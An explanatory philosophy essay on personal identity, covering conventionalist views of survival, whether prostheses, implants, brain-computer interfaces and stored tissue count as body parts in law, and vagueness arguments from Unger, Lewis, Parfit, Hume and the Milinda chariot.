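In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that whether someone survives depends mainly on that person's desires and feelings. In their example, Martha expects to survive the Teletransporter and Phyllida expects it to kill her. The two women agree about everything the machine does, and neither believes in souls. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think both are right. On their view, the machine would end Phyllida's existence because of what she cares about, though most people assume that she fears it because it would end her existence. She anticipates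 the experiences only of people who are physically continuous with her, so physical continuity is what makes someone the same person as Phyllida, while for Martha it is psychological continuity.

Caring about a future thing isn't always enough for a person to survive as that thing. A woman called Freddie might look forward to being a dustbin, but a dustbin has no experiences. If she were fully rational and knew the relevant facts, she couldn't anticipate being one, so she can't survive as one. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller add that people can't change such attitudes at will.

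Williams's problem about fear remains. If a man facing torture took a drug that permanently stopped him anticipating what happens to his body, this view might imply that someone else would suffer the pain, which is hard to believe. Conativists can say that he would still anticipate the pain if he were fully rational, but they deny that reason requires any particular basic desires.

In *Diachronic Self-making*, Kovacs reaches a similar view about Martha and Phyllida by appealing to people's beliefs about themselves. He assumes that people have temporal parts, and that any series of such parts makes up an object. If surgeons remove your cerebrum and both it and your body live on, at least two objects are candidates for being you. One, which Kovacs calls Thinker, goes with the cerebrum, and another, Breather, goes with the body. Both exist whatever you believe, but your beliefs about yourself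 determine which one your "I" refers to.

He applies the same rule to fission. Suppose a medical student divides into two people, one of whom becomes a doctor while the other drops out to become an artist. If the student had serious plans to become a doctor, and so believed this would happen, the doctor fits the student's beliefs better and is therefore the student. The student needn't have known the division was coming. The rule breaks most ties between people like Lefty and Righty, but it makes survival depend on things that seem irrelevant to it. If the student had planned to become an artist instead, the student would have been the artist.

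Kovacs also needs an exception for beliefs that rest on misleading evidence or a bad response to evidence. A paranoid person who thinks a mad scientist implanted all his older memories can't make himself twenty years old by believing that he is. But someone else might accept that a body and mind have continued from a toddler to him in the normal way, and still believe that he himself began twenty years ago. Kovacs thinks this person would be right.

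### When people change their minds

Suppose you enter the Teletransporter expecting to die, and the woman who steps out is sure that she was the one who entered. Kovacs says you are both right. Your "I" refers to Perisher, his name for something that ends in the machine. Hers refers to Survivor, which includes the stages both before and after teletransportation. Survivor shared your thought "I won't survive this", but that thought was about Perisher, so her only mistake is to think she had wrongly expected her own death.

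This makes it possible for two people to share one body before the machine is switched on. Kovacs accepts this and says that people can know who they are without being sure that they are alone. He leaves open a moral problem that is harder to accept. If you spend a week on a dull task for the sake of a later reward, you may have ruined the life of a thinker who exists only for that week.

Kovacs's view is an example of weak conventionalism, on which attitudes only select what "I" refers to from things that exist anyway. Strong conventionalists hold that attitudes help to make people exist or persist. If Ruth decides at forty that she was once a fetus, a weak conventionalist would say that her change of mind affects only whether "I" refers to something that has always included the fetus or to something else that never did. For a strong conventionalist, her change of mind could help determine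 whether she existed before she was born. Olson and Witt found this kind of implication unacceptable in narrative accounts.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller are harder to classify. They say that physical and psychological continuity do not depend on what anyone wants, and that attitudes determine only which of these makes someone the same person. This sounds like a weak role for attitudes, but Longenecker, in *Community-Made Selves*, attributes to their earlier work the strong claim that attitudes can bring objects into existence.

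### Whose attitudes count?

In the private version of conventionalism, discussed so far, each person's own attitudes settle what that person is. In the public version, the attitudes of the person's community also count, or even decide the matter. Miller's *Assessor Relative Conativism* explores another option, on which a claim such as "Phyllida will survive" can be true relative to Martha's attitudes and false relative to Phyllida's.

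Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue for the private version with the case of a man who cares only about the continuation of his mind. He wants his organs donated if an accident ever leaves his body in a vegetative state. When such an accident happens, doctors instead keep the body alive, and his family visits it and reads to it. Schechtman's person life view implies that he has survived. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it hard to accept that what he cares about has almost no bearing on whether he survives. But they accept that his family's practices may follow a different relation from the one he cares about, and they think some kind of pluralism about persons is the right response.

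Kovacs defends the private version by imagining that you have been saying "you" to what turns out to be the outer shell of an insect-sized alien. Once you find this out, you should use "you" for the alien inside, but the alien doesn't have to start using "I" for its shell. Longenecker replies that you change your mind because you learn that the shell is only a vehicle, like a car, and not because of how the alien thinks of itself.

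In Longenecker's example, a man named Orin believes that teletransportation kills people but moves to a place where everyone treats it as travel. One day he is found unconscious, and rescuers teletransport him to hospital. The man who wakes up there believes that Orin is dead, calls himself Jurgen and says he is less than a year old. His friend Seika later explains that when she asks whether "you" went to school, she means someone who survives teletransportation. Longenecker thinks this gives Jurgen a reason to change how he uses "I", just as Jurgen explaining what he means by "I" would give Seika a reason to change how she uses "you". Neither can settle the matter alone, so they have to negotiate, as a British and an American speaker might if "having tea" meant eating a muffin to one and only drinking tea to the other.

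In a second example, Seika moves to a community where people think teletransportation is fatal. She signs a one-year lease, knowing that everyone there takes the name on a lease to refer to someone who wouldn't survive teletransportation, but she doesn't mention that she disagrees. Three months later she teletransports, and the landlord gives the apartment to someone else. Longenecker thinks the landlord is within his rights. A Canadian who rents a room in the United States for "400 dollars" can't pay in Canadian dollars just because she privately meant those. If Seika and the landlord had both had good reason to be unaware of the disagreement, and were unaware of it, there would be no fact about whom the lease named.

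The lease example shows that a private intention doesn't control what a word means in an agreement with someone else. A court could decide who gets the apartment without deciding whether Seika died in the machine, so the example leaves that question open. It is still a problem for Kovacs, because on his view attitudes settle only what "I" refers to.

Longenecker accepts that people's own attitudes can determine what "I" refers to when they talk to themselves. If we extend this to body parts, a man who disowns his leg might be right when he tells himself it isn't part of him and wrong when he says the same thing to a surgeon. We can tolerate this result if the question is only what "I" refers to, but it is much harder to accept as an account of which parts belong to him.

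### Merricks's realism

Merricks defends realism, the view that personal identity over time is never a matter of convention. He asks who "honestly fears death by paradigm shift". Conventions can cause someone's death, as when a queen uses her authority to order a beheading, but Merricks rejects the idea that our persistence partly consists in conventions.

That idea is plausible for nations. Whether today's Germany is the Germany of 1948 may depend partly on how people agree to talk, because a nation is arguably nothing more than people, territory and conventions. Merricks argues that people are not like this:

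1. If our persistence partly consists in conventions, so does our existence.
2. If our existence partly consists in conventions, then the existence of a fully developed, conscious human organism is not enough for someone like you or me to exist.
3. But it is enough.

It follows that our persistence does not partly consist in conventions. Someone could object that a person needs oxygen even though a conscious organism is enough for a person to exist, so a person might need conventions too. Merricks replies that a conscious organism can't exist without whatever else a person needs. It could exist for an hour without any conventions about persons, so a person doesn't need them. Someone could also claim that organisms are themselves products of convention. But then our evolutionary ancestors would presumably be products of our conventions too, and many of them lived before anyone had conventions.

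Merricks also finds strong conventionalism circular, because people have to exist before they can make conventions. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller have replied that simpler creatures could have had forerunners of our conventions, as squirrels do when they store nuts for the winter. Longenecker, in *Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference*, answers with an example adapted from Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a creature exactly like an adult human being, in a world where nothing has had attitudes before. The creature could apparently think without any earlier conventions, which makes it very hard to defend the claim that attitudes bring thinkers into existence.

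None of this refutes weak conventionalism. Merricks says that a view on which we only choose what our names and concerns are about is really a form of realism, because every candidate persists independently of our choices. Kovacs agrees that the candidates persist independently. The two still disagree about whether there are many thinkers in Merricks's chair, as Kovacs's argument requires, or only one. In *There Is No Such Thing as Conventionalism about Personal Identity*, Olson (2024) makes a similar complaint about the whole debate, arguing that some versions of conventionalism make sense but aren't really conventionalist, others are conventionalist but make no sense, and the rest aren't very interesting. Kovacs's view makes sense, but Olson and Merricks have good reason to say that it makes less depend on us than "self-made" suggests.

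### Does "I" refer to whoever is thinking?

Weak conventionalism has an odd consequence too. When the noseless overlapper thinks "I have a nose", its "I" refers to something else. We normally assume that "I" refers to whoever is thinking, and that assumption seems especially important when we wonder whether we will survive.

Longenecker tries to keep both ideas by letting the reference of "I" depend on the context. In his example, a woman named Priya is about to be teletransported and asks an attendant, "Will I survive?" She is worried that the machine will break down, and the attendant answers her question by telling her that it almost never does. Half an hour later she asks again. She now accepts that the machine will work perfectly, but wants to know whether the woman who steps out will really be her.

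Longenecker says that attitudes settle what "I" refers to in the first question, because Priya is asking about ordinary facts. In the second question, those facts are no longer in doubt, and "I" refers to the thinker itself. No attitude can affect whether that thinker survives.

However, if many overlapping things are asking whether they would survive the machine, each is asking about itself, and one would survive while another wouldn't. Longenecker accepts that Priya can't find out which one she is. Some of the candidates would exist longer only if she used the machine, so he thinks that the reasons for and against cancel out, and that it is all right for her to go. If the thinkers are momentary stages instead, none of them would survive whether she made the trip or stayed at home.

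This explains what frightens Priya the second time better than Kovacs's account does, but it brings back the ignorance that the self-making view was supposed to remove. When a nurse asks Ruth whether she has a nose, she can say "I do" and know that she is right. But the overlapper problem is like Priya's second question, because it arises when all the facts about Ruth's body are already settled. If "I" refers to the thinker in such cases, and the noseless overlapper is one of the thinkers, Ruth can't rule out that she is the overlapper. She could if she were the only thinker there, as Merricks believes, but then the self-making view would have had no puzzle to solve.

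## Which body parts and devices deserve the protection given to a person?

Suppose an attacker smashes Sam's artificial leg while Sam is wearing it, but doesn't touch the rest of him. Sam thinks of the leg as part of himself and the attacker doesn't. A court can't let either man's opinion settle whether this was an injury or damage to property, because the answer affects them both.

If the leg is property, it may belong to someone else, such as an insurer who lent it to Sam and can ask for it back. But nobody can own part of another person. English law separates people sharply from things. *Everyday Cyborgs* (Quigley and Ayihongbe, 2018) illustrates this with the case of a man who pushed his fingers against the inside of his jacket to imitate a gun. The House of Lords held that he did not possess an imitation firearm, because people can only possess things that are "separate and distinct"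 from themselves.

Courts also punish injury more severely. Quigley and Ayihongbe compare the maximum penalties in England at the time they wrote:

| Criminal damage | Penalty | Assault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least serious | Fine of 125 to 175 per cent of weekly income | Least serious common assault | The same fine |
| Moderate damage | Medium-level community order | Least serious assault causing actual bodily harm | High-level community order |
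| Significant damage | 12 weeks in custody | Next level of such assault | 51 weeks in custody |

Compensation differs too. The owner of damaged goods can claim the cost of repair or replacement and some further losses, such as car hire. An injured person can also claim for pain and for the loss of things they used to enjoy. The usual sums ranged from £1,950 for certain orthopaedic injuries to £322,060 for very severe brain damage.

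*The body of law* (Bublitz, 2022) describes a case in which airline staff damaged a paralysed man's specially designed wheelchair. He was essentially bedridden for the 11 months it took to repair. The airline offered him $1,500, the most it had to pay for damaged property.

### Does wearing a device make it part of someone?

*Get Your Paws off of My Pixels* compares an attack that misses with one that damages only the artificial limbs the victim is wearing. The second seems worse, and it also seems different from stealing the limbs from a house and destroying them. The paper concludes that attaching the limbs changes their moral status from objects to extensions of the person.

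That conclusion is premature, because smashing a prosthetic leg that Sam is wearing frightens him, could easily injure him and leaves him unable to walk away, while smashing a spare one in his wardrobe does none of these things. American courts already treat unwanted contact with someone's clothing or cane as battery, and as Bublitz points out, this protects the person without making the cane part of their body. An English court could treat damage to a leg that Sam is wearing as common assault, which doesn't require bodily injury.

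### Parts as things that ought to be protected

The philosopher Sean Aas thinks that biological and psychological theories wrongly fail to count prostheses as genuine body parts. In Aas's view, they give no good reason to exclude prostheses that wouldn't also exclude some ordinary organic parts. A biological theory might exclude Sam's prosthetic leg because it contains no living cells, but tooth enamel contains none either, and chipping someone's tooth is an injury. A psychological theory might exclude the leg because Sam has no feeling in it, but he doesn't feel his gall bladder either.

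Some accounts of bodily parthood include artificial parts. Francescotti's counts a pacemaker as part of the body, but it also counts a useless clump of dead cells, so we can't use it to decide which parts deserve special protection.

*Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* (Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin, 2020) explains that Aas defines a body part as something that social practices ought to protect in a certain way, because it is "critical to our functioning as equals in our actual social world". Societies that allowed slavery did not protect enslaved people's limbs as they protected other people's, but they should have, so those limbs still count as body parts under Aas's definition.

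The definition looks circular. We would normally say that nobody may smash Sam's leg because it is part of him. If "part of him" only means that others ought to protect it in this way, we have repeated the claim without giving a reason. Aas can avoid the circle by starting from Sam's need for the leg to live as an equal among other people. Because of that need, others ought not to damage it or take it from him, and this makes it a body part. Aas's account can then explain why the leg deserves protection, but it can't give the leg's being a body part as the reason, because the leg counts as a body part only because it deserves protection.

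Aas's reason also seems to cover both too little and too much. Nobody needs earlobes to live as an equal, yet cutting one off is a serious assault. Aas could reply that people can only live as equals if others leave their whole bodies alone, but then we must already know what belongs to the whole body. A diabetic's insulin, on the other hand, is critical but isn't a body part. According to Register's *The Depth of the Body* (2025), Aas also requires people to feel "profoundly attached" to a body part, and excludes things that are easy to replace. These conditions rule out insulin, but Reynolds and colleagues object that Aas still doesn't say how to decide what is critical, and their hard cases include eyeglasses and personal computers.

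Reynolds and colleagues nevertheless build on Aas's view to defend people who use ventilators at home. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of these people feared that if they went to hospital, doctors would give their ventilator to a patient with a better chance of survival. Reynolds and colleagues argue that a long-term user's ventilator is essential to how that person will function for the rest of their life, and is part of the story that they and others tell about them. They conclude that taking it would be morally like taking part of the person's body.

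Taking a ventilator from someone who can't breathe without it would kill them, which is usually reason enough not to do it. The comparison with a body part matters in a shortage, when someone may die whatever the doctors do. Doctors may not take one patient's lungs to save two others, but they may sometimes move a ventilator to another patient. Bublitz objects that calling a ventilator a body part rules out moving it before anyone has considered the other patients. Aas's definition doesn't avoid this objection, because we would have to consider those patients to decide whether the ventilator ought to have that much protection.

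### A heart, its molecules and a company's server

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads someone's brain activity and turns it into instructions for a device such as a wheelchair or a robotic arm. This can take more computing than an implant can easily do, so some systems send signals to a computer outside the body. A company's remote servers may also do some of the processing.

Register assumes that a brain-computer interface can be part of its user's body for moral purposes, but raises two problems with counting the server it relies on as part of the body too. A company owns the server but can't own part of a person. The company may also use a different server tomorrow, and something so easily replaced doesn't seem to be a body part. Carter and Palermos's view might suggest that using a pencil to think could make it part of your body. Register doubts this because a pencil is also easily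 replaced, and someone who sharpens your pencil while you nap doesn't violate your body.

If we tried to solve these problems by giving the user weaker rights over the server, such as a right only against harmful interference, the server would have less protection than a body does. People also have rights against harmless interference with their bodies. A doctor who performs a pelvic examination on an anaesthetised patient without her consent wrongs her even if the examination does her no harm. Weaker rights would also leave the company owning part of a person.

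Register's own solution starts with the heart. We can describe what is in your chest as something that circulates your blood, as your heart, or as an exact collection of matter. A transplant gives you a new heart, but something still circulates your blood. A heart constantly uses up glucose, so the exact collection of matter lasts only a moment, but you don't lose a body part each time a glucose molecule breaks down. You have an interest in keeping your heart, but not in keeping exactly that matter.

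Register calls this dimension "depth". A description is deeper if it specifies more microscopic detail, and an object's depth depends on the description that defines it. A water molecule must consist of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, which is a deep definition. A heart need only be an organ that circulates an organism's blood, so it can exchange its molecules and continue to exist. Register argues that things below a certain depth are not parts of the body in the sense that matters morally.

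| Level of description | Heart | BCI |
|---|---|---|
| The job | Circulating blood | Turning brain activity into instructions |
| The lasting thing that does the job | The heart | The running software |
| What it consists of or runs on at one moment | An exact collection of molecules | A particular server |

On this account, the heart and the running software are parts of the body, but the collection of molecules and the server are not. The company can own the server without owning any part of the user. The software lasts even when the servers change. Technicians may repair or replace a server without asking the user, as long as the software keeps running properly. If they interrupt or manipulate the software, they interfere with the user's body. Register suggests that the company may therefore have a duty to provide backup servers in case of a fire or power cut.

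Register accepts that water molecules are parts of the body in the everyday sense. So the moral sense of "part" must be narrower, like the sense in which Ruth's fingers are not part of her hockey team.

The account still needs a way to choose the right depth. Suppose a surgeon who is already operating on Ruth replaces her healthy kidney with an equally good one, without asking her. Her blood stays just as clean, but the surgeon has seriously wronged her. So protection must cover the kidney itself, not only its filtering of blood. Yet Register thinks that only the software matters when technicians replace a server. Presumably this is because Ruth has an interest in keeping her own kidney, while nobody has much interest in keeping a particular server. This is plausible, but it means that we can't decide what to protect from depth alone. As with Aas's account, we first have to know what matters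 to people.

The company may own the software too, but Register could say that it owns only the program it wrote, not the process running for a particular user. A major update would still change that process, so the company might need the user's consent even to fix a fault. That seems reasonable when the company is changing how someone moves or speaks.

### Tissue that has left the body

Courts have also dealt with the reverse case, in which something that was plainly part of a person leaves their body. In 1976, John Moore went to a hospital at the University of California, Los Angeles for treatment of leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen and, without telling him, arranged to use parts of it for research. For nearly seven years afterwards, Moore travelled from Seattle to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde had told him his health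 required it. Golde used Moore's white blood cells to develop a cell line, a supply of cells that keep reproducing in the laboratory. The university patented the cell line, and a company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

At that stage, the judges had to assume that these allegations by Moore were true. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that Moore could sue Golde for not disclosing his own research and financial interests before asking for consent, but could not sue for conversion, the wrong of interfering with someone else's property.

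The majority found no earlier case that supported Moore's claim to own the cells. California law also restricted the use of removed tissue and required its eventual destruction, which left a patient with few of an owner's usual rights. The patented cell line was a product of the researchers' work, distinct from the cells they took from Moore. Moore argued that his genetic material was more essential to his uniqueness than his name or face, but the majority answered that the genes the researchers wanted were the same in everyone.

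The majority also worried about innocent researchers. Someone can be liable for conversion without knowing that anything was wrong, so Moore's theory would have exposed every laboratory that received his cells to a lawsuit. A duty of disclosure protects patients without exposing those laboratories. The majority did not say that removed cells can never be property. Their ruling did not depend on whether the cells were still part of Moore, because the wrong they recognised began when he agreed to the operation without knowing Golde's plans, while his spleen was still inside him.

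Stored sperm is a more direct case, because the man it came from still intends to use it. In *BGHZ 124, 52* (1993), a university clinic lost sperm that a man had frozen before an operation that would leave him sterile. The German Federal Supreme Court treated the loss as a physical injury and held that he could claim damages for pain and suffering.

The judges reasoned that the law protects the body as the basis of someone's personality, not merely as physical matter. Skin or bone that doctors remove to put back later keeps a "functional unity" with the body in the meantime. A donated organ does not, because the donor intends it for someone else. By this rule, Ruth's new kidney stopped being part of its donor as soon as a surgeon removed it. Sperm was a special case because nobody would put it back into the man. But it was meant to perform a bodily function and was his only chance of having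 genetic children, so the judges thought it deserved the same protection as an egg that doctors remove, fertilise and return to a woman's body.

In *Yearworth and others v North Bristol NHS Trust* (2009), the judges of the English Court of Appeal disagreed about injury. Six men with cancer had stored sperm at a Bristol hospital before chemotherapy. One night in June 2003, the liquid nitrogen in the storage tanks ran low. The automatic refill system was not working, nobody refilled the tanks by hand, and the sperm thawed. The hospital trust admitted carelessness but argued that it owed the men nothing because the loss was neither an injury nor damage to their property.

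The men's lawyer pointed out that damaging the sperm inside their bodies would have been an injury, and asked why it should matter that the sperm had left their bodies, since it was still alive and they had kept it for its original purpose. The Court of Appeal replied that calling its loss a bodily injury would be a fiction with strange results. If one of the men had died before the accident, the same event would have injured all of them except him. If the hospital had destroyed the sperm after ten years, as the law required, that would also have been an injury, though not one the men could sue for.

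The judges treated the sperm as property. They described ownership as a collection of rights that need not all be present, and thought the important one here was the right to use the sperm. The men had produced it only to use it later, and the accident took away that chance. According to the Times law report on the case, the court held that stored sperm of this kind belonged to the patient and that its loss could support a claim in negligence.

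The two courts disagreed about whether the loss was an injury, but both allowed the men to claim. German law at the time allowed damages for pain and suffering only after a physical injury or loss of liberty, so a claim for lost property would have failed. The English judges noted that they faced no such restriction. The two rulings are therefore weak evidence about whether stored sperm is part of a man. The English answer is easier to accept, since the German one implies that part of a man's body can be stored in a freezer away from him.

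### Can someone take an implant back?

Patients who receive a device in a clinical trial may have to return it when the trial ends. One patient who had to give up a brain implant described it as a loss of self. This makes better sense as an answer to the characterization question, because the patient was still there to describe the loss and so can't have meant that they had ceased to exist. An implant can affect what someone is able to do and how they feel, so losing it may change who they are far more than losing a finger would. This is a strong reason not to force anyone to give up an implant, but it doesn't show that the implant was a body part, since people also say they have lost themselves after a divorce.

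*The ethics of explantation* proposes that a patient has essentially the same right to an implant as to a natural body part if the implant replaces such a part or does much of its work. The right comes from what the implant does in the patient's body, not from a gift or sale, so it applies even to a device from a clinical trial. This rule clearly covers a pacemaker, but its implications are less clear for a brain implant that does something no natural organ does.

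A British government notice from 1983 stated that an implant becomes the property of the person who receives it and stays theirs after removal. Quigley and Ayihongbe doubt that this has any firm basis in law. Treating the implant as property also doesn't fit the idea that it has become part of the person.

Even an undisputed right to keep an implant may not protect someone who depends on it. When one manufacturer stopped supporting its retinal implants, people whose devices broke down lost the sight the implants had given them, even though nobody had removed the devices from their bodies.

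### A boundary for legal purposes

Bublitz argues that the human body has several boundaries, each reasonable for some purpose but none right for the law as it stands. Counting everything inside the skin would include bullets lodged in the body and swallowed packets of cocaine. Counting only biological material would exclude dental implants, which a French court reportedly treated as part of the person. Counting whatever helps the body function might include a ventilator and even the hospital's wiring. Counting only what feels like part of one's body would exclude a healthy leg that feels alien to its owner, which would remove the ethical problem of amputating it.

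Bublitz concludes that the law must draw its own boundary for the body by considering everyone it affects, including people who own or make devices and strangers who need to know what they may touch. Bublitz thinks the old-fashioned boundary is best, where the body is flesh and blood and ends at the skin. Most implants and prostheses would legally remain things. Lawmakers could make exceptions for some, such as pacemakers and artificial limbs, through an official procedure, as long as this did not unduly limit anyone else's rights.

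Sam may still have more than a claim for a broken object, because someone can violate a person's bodily integrity without touching the body. If a thief takes a diabetic's insulin and the diabetic falls ill, the thief has harmed the diabetic's body, although the insulin was never part of it. Bublitz applies the same reasoning to devices that restore ordinary abilities. Smashing Sam's leg would violate his bodily integrity if it left him unable to walk, and damaging the paralysed man's wheelchair might violate his.

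Bublitz finds some support for this in a European Court of Human Rights case about a disabled woman whose prison refused to let her bring her wheelchair's battery charger. The court found her treatment in prison degrading. One judge added that measures which compensate for a disability become part of a person's "physical integrity". Bublitz thinks we can accept the judge's point without treating the wheelchair or its charger as part of her body.

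For implants that belong to someone else, Bublitz suggests either transferring ownership to the user and compensating the previous owner, or preventing the owner from enforcing any claim that would require surgery. An owner could still ask for a device back if it comes off easily, unless the user had bought it or had some other right to it.

The proposal gives the right result in most of these cases, and it explains why damaging a wheelchair can be so much worse than damaging a bicycle. But it treats artificial and natural limbs differently. If Sam had a spare leg within reach, breaking his artificial one might only have been property damage, whereas breaking a natural leg would be an injury however well he could manage without it. Devices that give people extra abilities would be protected only as property. Bublitz accepts these differences because devices, unlike natural limbs, have makers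 and sellers, and their users can replace them.

Bublitz and Register would both object if a company carelessly cut off a BCI that someone had a right to use. They seem to disagree about a company that decides to end its service. Bublitz thinks this violates the user's bodily integrity only if the company had a duty to continue. Register counts the running software as part of the user's body, so switching it off looks more like removing an organ. But a right to a body part doesn't normally include a right to other people's resources to keep it working. Ruth's right to her kidney doesn't oblige anyone to give her blood. Even if Register is right about the software, the user would still need a contract or law requiring the company to keep the service running until another operator can take it over.

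## Is there always a fact about where a person ends?

Even if lawmakers follow Bublitz and end the human body at the skin, its boundary still won't be exact. Ruth sheds dead skin all day. At any moment some molecules are coming loose from her, and it isn't clear whether they are still parts of her or only close to her.

### The Problem of the Many

Suppose there are 100 of these borderline molecules. Each could count as in or out, whatever we say about the others, so each one doubles the number of candidates for being Ruth's body. That gives 2 to the power of 100 candidates, or about 1.27 × 10^30. Even if we keep only those that include exactly 50 of the 100 molecules, about 1.01 × 10^29 remain.

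Every candidate has a heart and a working brain, so if one of them is a human body, it is hard to see why the others aren't. If none of them is, there is no body in the bed. Peter Unger called this the Problem of the Many in 1980. It arises for anything without a clean edge, such as a cloud, whose droplets thin out into the surrounding air. Unger first concluded that there are no clouds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003).

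In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger now treats his own existence as undeniable. He can accept that he has billions of overlapping bodies, each digesting the same piece of chocolate, but he finds it incredible that billions of thinkers are tasting it. He suggests this favours the view that each of us is a single non-physical mind that interacts with all those bodies at once. But anyone who believes in such minds must still explain why all the overlapping brains support one mind instead of one each.

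The problem also affects a person's beginning and end. In *Many, but almost one*, Lewis (1999) points out that even the most sudden death is gradual if we look closely enough. If people have temporal parts, there are many candidates for being Ruth that differ only in exactly when they begin or end.

### Almost one, undecided or hidden

Lewis has two replies, which he thinks work best together. The first is that the candidates are many but almost identical. Two candidates for being Ruth differ by at most 100 molecules out of more than 10^27, whereas conjoined twins who share only a finger are almost completely distinct. We often count by something looser than strict identity. If two roads merge for a short stretch, someone who crosses there can say they crossed one road. In the same way, we can say there is one person in the bed, because any people there are almost the same person.

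The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hud Hudson's objection that we also know how to count strictly, and when we do, there still seems to be only one thinker. Lewis's reply doesn't remove the extra thinkers either, but only makes them less alarming, since they share nearly all of one brain and presumably don't have separate experiences.

Lewis's other reply is that nobody has decided exactly which candidate the name "Ruth" refers to. A sentence is true if it would be true however we made that decision. "There is one person in the bed" is therefore true, because each way of deciding would pick out exactly one candidate. "Ruth includes molecule 17" is neither true nor false, because some decisions would make it true and others false. Oddly, this means that exactly one candidate is a person, although no candidate is definitely the one. Lewis compares it to owing someone a horse when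 there is no particular horse that you owe them.

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, either Ruth includes molecule 17 or she doesn't. Lewis answers that no secret fact could settle this, because we never decided how the use of our words should depend on secret facts. Ned Markosian places the sharp boundary in the world instead of in language. He holds that only some collections of particles make up an object, and that it is a brute fact which ones do. Terence Horgan objects that such facts would be completely unexplained and would follow no general principle.

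| Reply | Is there exactly one person in the bed? | Does Ruth include molecule 17? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost one | Close enough to true | Some candidates do and some don't |
| Undecided reference | Yes | Neither true nor false |
| Hidden edge | Yes | Yes or no, but nobody can know which |
| Parthood in degrees (van Inwagen) | Yes | To some degree |

Undecided reference is the most convincing reply in the case of stray molecules. It lets us count one person without positing hidden facts about where she ends, and nothing Ruth cares about depends on whether molecule 17 is part of her.

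It may also help with larger parts. Lewis gives the example of Fred, whose house has an attached garage. The house with the garage and the house without it differ too much to be almost identical, but Fred plainly has one house. If nobody has settled whether "house" includes the garage, "Fred has a house" is true either way. Ruth's steel hip could be like the garage. "Ruth is in bed" would be true whether or not she includes the hip, while "Ruth is partly made of steel" would be neither true nor false. But this works only if nothing favours one answer over the other, and defenders of the Life Account think the hip's lack of metabolism settles the matter.

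### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

It matters much less to Ruth whether a molecule is part of her than whether she will be alive tomorrow. Parfit argues that the question of whether someone will be alive can lack an answer too. He imagines that scientists recorded the state of every cell in the film star Greta Garbo when she was 30, and that surgeons can now replace any proportion of a patient's cells with cells that resemble Garbo's. The more they replace, the fewer of the patient's memories and traits remain.

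Suppose the patient is Ruth. The percentages here are examples from a range with thousands of steps.

| Cells replaced | Who wakes up | Is she Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ruth, unchanged | Yes |
| 1% | A woman with nearly all of Ruth's memories, who now enjoys acting | Yes |
| 30% | A woman with most of Ruth's memories and some that fit Garbo's life | Probably |
| 50% | A woman who resembles each of them about equally | Unclear |
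| 99% | A woman like Garbo, with a few of Ruth's habits | Almost certainly not |
| 100% | A copy of Garbo, made entirely of new matter | No |

When the new cells are exact duplicates, we can say that the patient survives every operation. We can't say that here, since the last woman has no connection with Ruth. So either there is a sharp line somewhere in the range between the operations Ruth survives and those she doesn't, or for some of the operations there is no answer to whether she survives.

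If there is a sharp line, Ruth survives one operation but not the next, which differs by only a few cells and perhaps one memory. No experiment could find that line. Surgeons could replace half of Ruth's cells and ask the patient who she is, but her answer would not be evidence, because a patient in the middle of the range might think she was Ruth whether or not she was.

Parfit says a soul could provide a boundary that experiments would reveal. If Ruth's mind depended on a soul, surgeons might replace many of her cells without changing her memories, then replace a few more and find a completely different mind. He thinks the evidence is strongly against this, because mental life depends on the brain and psychological links can weaken to any degree.

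Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range, the question "Is she Ruth?" has no answer. He compares people to clubs. If a club stops meeting and some of its members later start one with the same name and rules, we may know everything that happened without knowing whether it is the same club. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he calls such questions empty, meaning that their possible answers describe the same outcome in different words.

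This is very hard to accept from Ruth's point of view, for the reason Williams gave in discussing A's fear of torture. Parfit admits that if the woman who wakes up is in agony, we can't make sense of the idea that she is partly Ruth.

An epistemicist can accept a hidden line without believing that anything important happens there. The line would be the point at which the words "same person" stop applying, just as removing one grain of sand might stop "heap" from applying. This weakens Parfit's objection that so small a change could not make the difference. But it also concedes most of his view, because such a line would give Ruth no good reason to welcome one operation and dread the next.

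It can also be unclear how many people there are. Parfit also imagines that he can disconnect the two halves of his brain by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes left in a physics exam, he divides his mind for ten minutes, tries a different calculation with each hand, and then reunites it. Afterwards he remembers doing both. Parfit holds that "one person with a divided mind" and "two people" would describe the same events. This example supports him less than the Combined Spectrum does, because nearly everyone will say that one person took the exam.

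There may also be no answer in cases that don't fall halfway between two clear ones. When surgeons move Joe's cerebrum into Chuck's head, we know where the brain tissue and the memories have gone. Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, argues that there is still no fact about whether bodily or psychological continuity is the right criterion. In his view, our talk of persisting people has two candidate meanings, and nothing settles which one we use. This would explain why the same story can support both theories. But animalists can reply that the candidates aren't equally good, since the thinking-animal argument gives us a reason to say that we are animals.

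### Was there ever a single thing to bound?

David Hume thought we were wrong to look for one lasting self. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he reports that when he looks for himself, he finds only particular perceptions, such as heat, love or pain. He concludes that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". Because the perceptions resemble and cause one another, we move easily from one to the next and imagine a single thing that lasts.

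On Hume's view, we should expect unclear cases. The relations between perceptions can weaken gradually, and he says we have "no just standard" for deciding when they no longer deserve to be called identity. He regards many disputes about personal identity as grammatical rather than philosophical.

A much older Buddhist text, *The Questions of King Milinda*, uses a chariot to make a similar point. The monk Nāgasena tells the king that "Nāgasena" is only a name and that there is no person to be found behind it. The king objects that in that case anyone who killed him would not be a murderer. Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there, and the king says he came by chariot. Nāgasena then gets him to agree to three claims:

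1. The chariot is not its axle, its wheels or any other single part.
2. It is not all the parts together.
3. It is not something separate from the parts.

The king concludes that "chariot" is a name we use because the parts are there. Nāgasena says that his own name is likewise one we use because his body and states of mind are there.

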